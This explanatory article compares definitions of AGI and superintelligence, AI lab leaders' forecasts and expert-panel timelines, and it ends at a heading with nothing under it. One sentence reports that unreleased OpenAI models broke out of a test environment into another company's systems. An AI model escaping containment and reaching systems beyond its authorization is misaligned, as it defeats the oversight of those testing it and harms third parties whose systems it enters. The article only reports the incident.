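# How long is the gap between AGI and superintelligence? Lab leaders' forecasts and the evidence

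## What do AGI and superintelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that does most cognitive work about as well as a human. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive field, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in a 2014 book. In December 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less, and that "a long continuation" would separate it from superintelligence, TIME reported. Governments, companies and everyone else would have the time between the first AGI and the first ASI to get used to human-level machines before dealing with much stronger ones. The length of that gap depends on the technology and, more than one might expect, on how people define the two terms.

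### Where people draw the lines

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to steer it through every task, however clever its answers. The charter gives no figure for "most" and doesn't specify whether the work includes nursing or plumbing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, raises the same difficulty. TIME reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, defined AGI financially, as a system able to generate the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, which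 was then $100 billion. A fairly narrow product could earn that much, while a price war could prevent a general one from doing so.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examines the routes by which AI might continue to develop after AGI, whenever AGI arrives, and the frictions it might face. The report places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This corresponds to "competent" on Levels of AGI, an older DeepMind scale on which "expert" begins at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and "superhuman" means better than every human (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). The scale grades autonomy separately from performance (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). A system could therefore meet DeepMind's definition of AGI but not OpenAI's, either because it needs supervision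 or because it only equals the typical worker.

Their definition requires an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It has to do this in virtually every field and about ten times faster, finishing in a year or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. A large enough group with good enough tools could build an ASI first and give it the problem, in which case no machine could ever win. Millions of copies running in parallel can count as one ASI.

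Genewein and colleagues treat AGI and superintelligence as points on a single continuum. To define the continuum precisely, they use the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. They do not calculate any scores, and the two points can be placed wherever on the continuum is useful.

Altman's yardsticks for superintelligence are looser. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that on the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, Altman proposed that a superintelligence would do a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one helped by AI. That last condition makes the test harder, since the AI helping the person may itself be an AGI. In New Delhi in February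 2026, Altman left that condition out. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, quotes him as saying that superintelligence would outdo any executive "at some point on its development curve", and Outlook Business' *By 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity* reports that he said the same of top scientists. This wording allows for early versions of superintelligence that can't yet outdo either group. Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in technological breakthroughs* reports another interview, in which Altman said that a tripling of the world's rate of scientific progress, or perhaps a tenfold rise, would feel like the arrival of superintelligence. That test measures results, which depend on equipment, money and permissions as well as on intelligence.

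Two more sets of definitions fall in the middle of the range. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do, from "full AGI", which can match everything the human mind has achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects three to six years between them, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines ASI relative to the ability of the median professional, *m*, and that of the best human, *b*. ASI begins at *b* + 2(*b* − *m*), which is three times as far above the median as the best human is. This formula requires a scale on which such distances can be added, which exists for chess but is hard to specify for statecraft.

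| The bar, roughly from lower to higher | What it defines | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the median human on most cognitive tasks | AGI ("minimal AGI" for Legg) | Genewein and colleagues; Legg |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | AGI | OpenAI |
| Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" | AI Futures Project |
| Covers the full range of human cognition, exceptional feats included | "Full AGI" | Legg |
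| Does the most demanding jobs better than any person | Superintelligence | Altman |
| Exceeds the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional | ASI | AI Futures Project |
| Outperforms tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | ASI | Genewein and colleagues |

### How the definitions set the gap

The gap is long partly by definition if AGI means the top row of the table, a system comparable to an ordinary office worker, and ASI means the bottom row, a system that surpasses an entire scientific discipline. The gap is almost zero if it runs from full AGI to Altman's threshold for superintelligence, because a machine that can produce new theories in every science is already close to one that runs a laboratory better than its director. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence,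 somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. One forecaster's AGI could therefore be the same machine as another's superintelligence, with no gap between them.

Legg's figures show how much the length of the gap depends on the definition of AGI. If ASI, on some fixed definition, comes eight years after minimal AGI, an observer who counts from full AGI will report a gap of two to five years instead of eight, even though the machines are the same.

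Altman's wording is loose in this way, since he described the passage from "what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". A year later he proposed that people agree that AGI had gone "whooshing by". His proposal relies on a lenient definition of AGI, which lengthens the gap to superintelligence by starting it earlier.

The wording of a question can change expert forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, though many readers would take the two descriptions to mean nearly the same thing. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data and definitions, so differences of definition do not explain all disagreement.

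### Uneven ability

Real AI systems have what researchers call "jagged" abilities, far above human level in some fields and below it in others, so they don't move neatly from one row of the table to the next. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to measure this unevenness. It divides human cognition into ten domains, following a standard psychological theory, and scores AI systems on each. It puts GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at 57%. These totals hide large differences between domains, with strong results in some and severe weakness in others, above all long-term memory. The paper also warns of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness and so looks more general than it is.

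Those scores are out of date, but AI abilities are still uneven. Genewein and colleagues list feats from 2026 that include a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantage of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. No median human could do either. Yet they still count continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills and knowledge after training, among the large open problems.

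If AGI requires human-level ability in every field, it arrives only when AI reaches that level in its weakest field. By then, AI may have been superhuman in its strongest fields for years. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Many effects that people associate with superintelligence, in mathematics or software for example, could come before AGI.

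Uneven abilities also lengthen the gap. Under DeepMind's definitions, AGI has to manage *most* cognitive tasks, while ASI has to excel at *virtually all* of them. A system can therefore qualify as AGI while still weak in several fields, and part of the time until ASI will go into bringing those up to the ordinary human level. A long gap under such definitions could result from a few persistent weaknesses and provide little evidence of how hard it is to surpass the best human minds.

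People are also unlikely to agree on when either milestone was reached. Legg's test for AGI requires that teams of people with full access to the system search for a weak point for months and find none. The DeepMind bar for ASI is even harder to test, because nobody will assemble tens of thousands of experts for ten years to run the comparison. Genewein and colleagues admit that people might not recognize an ASI if they had one, particularly if they gave it only mundane tasks.

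Some critics reject the human comparison altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because humans differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and that humans are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks instead. On that view, AGI has no arrival date, so there is no gap to measure. The criticism is sound as far as definitions go, but how much it matters depends on the length of the gap. If reasonable people can disagree by two years about when AGI arrived, a claim that ASI followed within six months is close to meaningless, but a claim that it took twenty years is still informative, and Altman's forecast is of this second kind.

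### Transformative AI and takeoff

AGI and ASI are defined by ability, while transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2016, meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI*, an explanatory page on the Effective Altruism Forum, also uses the term in a slightly different sense, for any AI *powerful enough* to transform society. Under the first definition, transformative AI cannot exist before it has transformed society, but under the second it could exist for years before society changes, and how likely such a delay is has to be judged from evidence. Neither definition requires AGI, since a system with glaring weaknesses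 could still transform the economy through its strengths. An expensive AGI, meanwhile, might change rather little.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In principle this is the same interval as the gap between AGI and ASI, but forecasters measure it from different starting points. The AI Futures Project starts from the "automated coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company, which need not be an AGI. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, starts even earlier, when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. Davidson expected AI to go from 20% to 100% in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within a year after that. His forecast is therefore a takeoff of up to about four years,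 but a gap of a year or less if measured from the point where AI can do every job.

When AGI arrives and how long the step from AGI to superintelligence (ASI) takes are separate questions, although people often speak of "short timelines" and "fast takeoff" as if one implied the other. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI Futures model, expected a later start than the model did but a somewhat faster takeoff. Lifland distrusted some of the model's simplifications and pushed its median timeline back from late 2030 to mid-2032. Lifland also raised the chance of reaching ASI within a year of the automated coder from 26% to 30%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. In 2024, Altman described the reverse combination, with AGI very soon and ASI a long way off.

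Progress is smooth if each system is only a little better than the last, and sudden if ability leaps. Smooth progress can still be fast. Some writers used to call it "slow takeoff", which Davidson considers a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten compares it to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimeter away, yet the face is steep. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an essay by Cotra and Piper, argues that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over and reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

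Progress can be fast without sudden jumps, at least in the inputs to AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it rises a thousandfold in three years. It is uncertain whether ability rises with it. If each further gain in ability needs exponentially more compute, the same growth produces only slow, steady improvement. Sudden jumps do not guarantee fast progress either, since a field can leap forward once and then stall for a decade.

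In Altman's phrase, "continuation" suggests that there will be no break, and "long" describes the duration. Evidence that AI improves steadily from one model to the next supports "continuation" but doesn't show whether the gap will be long.

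## What have AI company leaders forecast for AGI and for superintelligence?

Few AI company leaders have put dates on both AGI and superintelligence, so readers have to infer the gap they expect from remarks made months apart, often with different definitions. Altman has said the most on the subject, and his date for superintelligence moved several years closer between 2024 and 2026.

### Altman's forecasts up to January 2025

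In May 2023, OpenAI described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and said it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In September 2024, Altman wrote on his blog that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", though "it may take longer". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, pointed out that this is open-ended, since 2,000 days are about five and a half years and 5,000 are almost fourteen. Altman named no year, but counting 2,000 to 4,000 days from the post gives a range from March 2030 to September 2035.

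The phrase "a long continuation" came ten weeks later, on December 4, 2024, when the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Altman before a live audience at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. The fuller quotation in Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* includes a sentence on safety that TIME left out. Altman made five separate claims:

- AGI will arrive "sooner than most people in the world think".
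- It "will matter much less" than they think.
- Many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment".
- After AGI the world goes on mostly as before, except that "the economy moves faster, things grow faster".
- There is then "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

These five claims don't depend on one another, so evidence for one does little to support the others. AGI could arrive early and still matter a great deal. Even if superintelligence followed AGI within months, daily life could go on much as before for a few years because firms and governments are slow to adopt new tools. A long gap wouldn't make AGI unimportant, since machines that equal human workers could change the economy without ever surpassing them.

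The first claim is easy to satisfy because the more than 2,700 AI researchers in the survey TIME cites put the chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027 at only 10%. The claim about the gap is harder to test because Altman gave no number and no fixed threshold for AGI. The episode summary of The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) describes AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. It is hard to see how such a machine could matter little, so Altman probably meant something less capable.

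A month later, in a blog post called *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He said the company was beginning to aim past AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The post gave no date for either, but Altman told Bloomberg around the same time that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. In the same interview, he called AGI "a very sloppy term".

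Altman's dates from these months allow a gap of anywhere from about 14 months to more than ten years. The gap would be shortest if AGI came at the very end of Trump's term and superintelligence after 2,000 days, and longest if AGI came at the start of the term and superintelligence after 4,000 days. The midpoints of the two ranges are about six years apart, which is consistent with the long continuation Altman described.

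### Altman's forecasts since then

Altman's tone changed in June 2025, when he opened his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can turn back. He added that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". He also gave dates for lesser milestones, expecting AI to produce new scientific insights by 2026 and robots to do physical tasks in the real world by 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Altman therefore believed that takeoff had started by June 2025, though he had not said by then that OpenAI had AGI.

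In September 2025, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) treats this as a forecast of when AI will surpass human intelligence. The 2030 date falls in the earliest part of the "few thousand days". However, the criterion is loose, since chess programs could already do things that people could not.

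Altman made three statements in early 2026 that suggest different timelines. He said in a Forbes profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Days later, according to techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* (2026), he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". Then, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, he said that OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". No other speaker at the summit gave a shorter timeline, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. As support, Altman cited results in mathematics and physics, including First Proof, an event in which an OpenAI model solved seven of ten research-level problems that had no published proof. He added, "We could be wrong, but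 it bears serious consideration," according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026).

That speech contained two forecasts that are easy to confuse. Altman forecast early superintelligence in a couple of years, which from February 2026 means early 2028. He also thought that by the end of 2028, data centers might contain more of the world's "intellectual capacity" than people do. This second forecast is about quantity, so billions of copies of an AI no cleverer than an average graduate could fulfill it without any of them being superintelligent. Still, "a couple" is vague, and the end of 2028 is a fair outer limit for both.

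In July 2026, Altman said on the podcast Relentless, "We're now, like, in the singularity." News outlets defined the word differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes it as the point at which AI can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) describes it as AI surpassing humans. The first definition would place Altman's claim at the start of the transition to superintelligence, and the second much nearer the end. He also said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point, so he may not have meant to mark a threshold.

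Altman's clearest statement on AGI came in an August 2026 interview with TIME. He said, as quoted by Lockwood, that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) presents the forecast alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but Altman's comments suggest that he also had discovery in mind. He expected Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". At the time, OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to strengthen its safeguards, after unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

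If OpenAI has an internal AGI at the end of 2026 and early superintelligence arrives in early 2028, the gap is about 14 months. If early superintelligence takes until the end of 2028, the gap is two years. Altman made his AGI and superintelligence forecasts six months apart and did not state the gap in either.

Altman's remarks since August suggest that superintelligence is even closer. At an event in Abu Dhabi late in 2026, he said that AI had mostly been less clever than the best scientists at the start of the year and was now mostly cleverer, according to 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. In February he had used outdoing top scientists as a yardstick for superintelligence. The two statements are similar, though doing better research than scientists also takes judgment about what to work on and the patience to spend years on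 it. On December 1, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known to humanity in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He added that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027.

### Has OpenAI declared AGI?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to declaring that AGI had arrived when the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. He ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". But he said AGI's arrival was his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps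 to this model.

Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been tempted to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. So within about two weeks, Altman said that AGI would exist by the end of the year and that the term meant little, while OpenAI's other leader said that AGI had probably arrived. OpenAI does not appear to have formally declared AGI by early December. In July, traders on the prediction market Polymarket had put the chance that it would announce AGI before the end of the year at 11%, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*.

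OpenAI has had reason to be careful about using the term "AGI". TIME reported in January 2025 that under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI was achieved. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so a remark at a press briefing would not end Microsoft's access.

Counting from Brockman's date for AGI, September 2026, the gap is about a year and a half if superintelligence arrives in early 2028 and a little over two years if it arrives at the end of 2028. If AGI had already gone "whooshing by," as Altman suggested in December 2025, the gap would be between two and three years. All of these starting points give a gap of less than five years.

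### What other leaders have forecast

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has been more cautious than Altman. On a livestream with Altman in October 2025, Pachocki said deep learning systems might be "less than a decade away from superintelligence", according to the website steamdeveloper. He described superintelligence as systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions, a less demanding definition than DeepMind's. He gave no date for AGI, but OpenAI set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by early 2028, The Decoder reported. Pachocki defined such a researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

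If the automated researcher counted as AGI, Pachocki's dates would allow a gap of up to about seven and a half years, from early 2028 to October 2035. That figure is weak because a system could do research well without being AGI, and because "less than a decade" is an outer limit that also allows superintelligence to arrive much earlier. OpenAI has kept to the first part of the schedule. In August 2026, Pachocki said Astra was the "automated AI research intern" he had promised for September, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026).

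Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, forecasts a single milestone, which he calls "powerful AI" rather than AGI. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or between early 2027 and early 2028, but might take considerably longer.

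In January 2025, TIME listed Amodei's forecast among the predictions that AGI is close, while Lockwood records it as a prediction of superintelligence. Both classifications are defensible. A Nobel-level mind in most fields is well above DeepMind's threshold for AGI but may be below its threshold for ASI, and millions of such minds working together might meet both. Amodei's forecast therefore implies no gap, because the machine he describes would already have crossed most of the distance that Altman's phrase covers.

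Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, is the only other leader here to have dated two milestones. TIME reported in January 2025 that Musk, like Amodei, thought AI could outsmart humans by 2026. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk said AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest. He expected AI to be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031, three to five years after the first milestone. In the same month, he declared that the singularity had begun.

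Musk's first milestone, an AI smarter than any human, is roughly what Altman means by superintelligence, since such an AI would outdo every chief executive and every scientist. By Altman's definition, then, Musk was forecasting superintelligence for 2026 or 2027 and gave no separate date for AGI. His three to five years would be the time between a weaker superintelligence and a stronger one. By DeepMind's definitions, those years cover the later part of the transition from AGI to ASI.

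DeepMind's leaders have said more about AGI than about what comes after it. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said in January 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He defines AGI strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. At the New Delhi summit a month later, he questioned whether current designs could reach AGI at all, Hindustan Times reports. By May he was saying that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity and that AI might have a hundred times the impact of the industrial revolution, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. He gave no date for superintelligence in these statements, so they imply no particular gap. But his definition of AGI is so strict that much of what other people call the gap would come before AGI as he defines it.

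Shane Legg, the other DeepMind co-founder in this group, put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. If it arrives in 2028, his estimate of three to six more years puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Legg gave no date for superintelligence. If it comes after full AGI, the gap between minimal AGI and superintelligence is at least three to six years, and his forecast sets no upper limit. Of the company leaders' forecasts, this one most supports a long gap.

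Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, speaks almost entirely of superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he wrote that it was "now in sight". That October, he told investors that some people expected it within a few years and others in five, six, seven years or more, and that Meta would build enough computing capacity to be ready for the most optimistic case. He did not endorse any of these timelines or treat AGI as a separate stage before superintelligence.

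In mid-2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies most of these laboratories with chips, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation, according to Știrile ProTV.

| Speaker and date of forecast | AGI or nearest equivalent | Superintelligence | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 to January 2025 | During Trump's term, so by January 2029 | "A few thousand days": March 2030 to September 2035 | 14 months to over 10 years |
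| Altman, February and August 2026 | Internal system that he would call AGI, by the end of 2026 | "Early versions" in a couple of years: early to late 2028 | 14 months to 2 years |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Probably already here | No date | None stated |
| Pachocki, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher by early 2028 (an OpenAI goal, not AGI) | Possibly before October 2035 | Up to 7.5 years from the automated researcher |
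| Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI", possibly in early 2027 to early 2028 | No separate milestone | None |
| Musk, January 2026 | Smarter than any human: 2026 or 2027 | Smarter than all humans combined: 2030 or 2031 | 3 to 5 years |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities: 50% by the end of the decade | No date | None stated |
| Legg, December 2025 | Minimal AGI: 50% by 2028; full AGI 3 to 6 years later | No date | At least 3 to 6 years from minimal AGI, if superintelligence comes after full AGI |
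| Zuckerberg, 2025 | No separate milestone | "In sight", no date | None |

The gaps in the last column are calculations from the speakers' dates, and none of the speakers has endorsed them.

### Do the leaders expect a long gap?

AI company leaders don't agree on how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence will be. Only Altman and Musk have dated two milestones, and their latest forecasts put the gap between them at anywhere from a little over one year to five years. Amodei and Zuckerberg each treat Altman's two milestones as a single event. Hassabis and Brockman have dated only the first milestone, so their forecasts are compatible with a gap of any length. Only Legg implies a minimum gap, of several years.

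Most of the variation in the gap reflects how the speakers define AGI and superintelligence. The gap is longer for those who set a low bar for AGI, as Legg does with the median human, or a high bar for superintelligence, as Musk does with the whole of humanity. Altman's gap in 2026 is short partly because he counts "early versions" of superintelligence. The gap between Altman's AGI and Musk's superintelligence would be three to five years. There may be no gap between Legg's minimal AGI, which he gives an even chance of arriving by 2028, and Altman's early superintelligence. Everyone in the table runs or helps to run a company that raises money on the promise of such systems, so their agreement on early dates is weaker evidence than the same agreement among outsiders would be.

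The gap between AGI and superintelligence in Altman's forecasts shrank mainly because he moved superintelligence earlier. In September 2024 his words implied March 2030 at the earliest, and by February 2026 he was talking about 2028. His AGI forecast moved much less and, if anything, moved later, from "whooshing by" in December 2025 to "not quite yet" in August 2026. A gap of 14 months to two years is shorter than a typical university degree.

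Altman's statements can be read as consistent, because a continuation may be long in the amount of change it contains even if it is short in years. DeepMind's researchers estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow a hundredfold in two years, and OpenAI might release several generations of models in that time, each building on the last. This reading is supported by Altman's June 2025 essay, in which he argued that the transition would feel gradual, and by his July 2026 remark that the curve had no single defining moment. His word "early" also supports it. If the first superintelligence in 2028 only just outdoes the best scientists, it may still be far short of OpenAI's description of "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

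Altman may want to slow the last stage of progress toward superintelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve. His proposal treats superintelligence as a range with many possible stopping points.

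This reading keeps the phrase defensible but makes it much less reassuring. At DealBook, Altman said that the world would mostly go on in the same way after AGI. People need years for that, however many generations of models are released in that time. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening" and to put regulation in place. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, which is longer than the time between AGI and early superintelligence on Altman's current dates.

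A simpler explanation is that Altman changed his mind. His 2024 forecasts allowed for a gap of about six years, AI then improved faster than he expected, and he moved his forecast for superintelligence to an earlier date without withdrawing the earlier remark. In that case, "a long continuation" was his view in December 2024, and his 2026 forecasts are the better guide to what he expects now.

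## What do independent forecasters expect?

Most forecasters outside the AI companies expect AGI later than the companies' leaders do, in some cases by more than twenty years. Few have said how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take. Those who have done so recently tend to expect months or a few years, whereas AI researchers who answered surveys in 2016 and 2022 thought it could take decades.

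### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed AI experts roughly every month since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* lists 119 experts who work on AI policy, 76 from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists and 68 economists. Only 20 of these experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters, who have records of high accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

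Panelists give probabilities and explain them in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, gives a median completion time of 44 minutes per survey. The four groups of experts largely agree. The institute compared each pair of groups on each suitable question from the first three surveys and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 cases, about what chance would produce. The panel's industry members are therefore not noticeably more optimistic than its professors, although most of the industry members don't work for a leading AI company.

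The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, on the same condition, expects AGI in 2047.

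Those years leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the experts' probability of AGI to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The experts expect faster progress in software. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it at a given success rate. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". The median expert in the eighth survey expected a model to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The experts therefore expect a gap of about twenty years between AI that can usually finish a day's programming and AI that can do almost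 any desk job.

They also think AI could change the world before it meets their definition of AGI. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture, a "technology of the millennium", and an 11% chance that it would rank higher, with the rise of humans. The total, 35%, is well above the roughly 20% chance they give to AGI by 2039. The comparison mixes averages with medians, but it suggests a fair number of panelists expect enormous effects from systems short of AGI. Among superforecasters, the most common answer rose in nine months from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

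### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

The panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 is about an internal system that he himself would call AGI. One occupation that is hard to automate, such as air traffic control, could therefore delay AGI by the panel's definition for years without affecting Altman's forecast.

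Definitions can't account for the whole difference. Shane Legg's "full AGI", which matches everything the human mind has achieved, is a higher bar than the panel's in most respects, yet his figures put it between 2031 and 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, have forecast an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about 2029 and 2033. The median panelist expects a somewhat less skilled system 17 to 21 years later. The panel's conditions on price, availability and voting might explain a few of those years, but hardly two decades. Most of the difference probably reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how many kinds of work it will master.

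One of LEAP's most quoted results is weaker evidence about that disagreement than it first seemed. In its first report, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures on its own. But panelists were forecasting a vote share, the percentage of the panel that would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would a panelist who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose "rapid" and otherwise expected no one to.

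Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in both the report and its online summary, which now describe the 23% as a prediction about how panelists will vote. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way the Institute did. If so, the answers mix two different quantities, and rewording the report can't separate them. The 2026 AGI question also depends on a vote, but it doesn't have this flaw because it explicitly asks for the probability that a majority will agree and the year when that will happen. It can still give a late date, since experts may take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

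The eighth survey included a separate question on when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive, but the Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights don't include the results. The institute's next two surveys covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on a survey that ended on July 7, 2026, covers possible benefits. The panel's latest published dates for AGI are therefore from spring 2026, before the summer and autumn's results in mathematics.

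### Who has forecast the gap itself?

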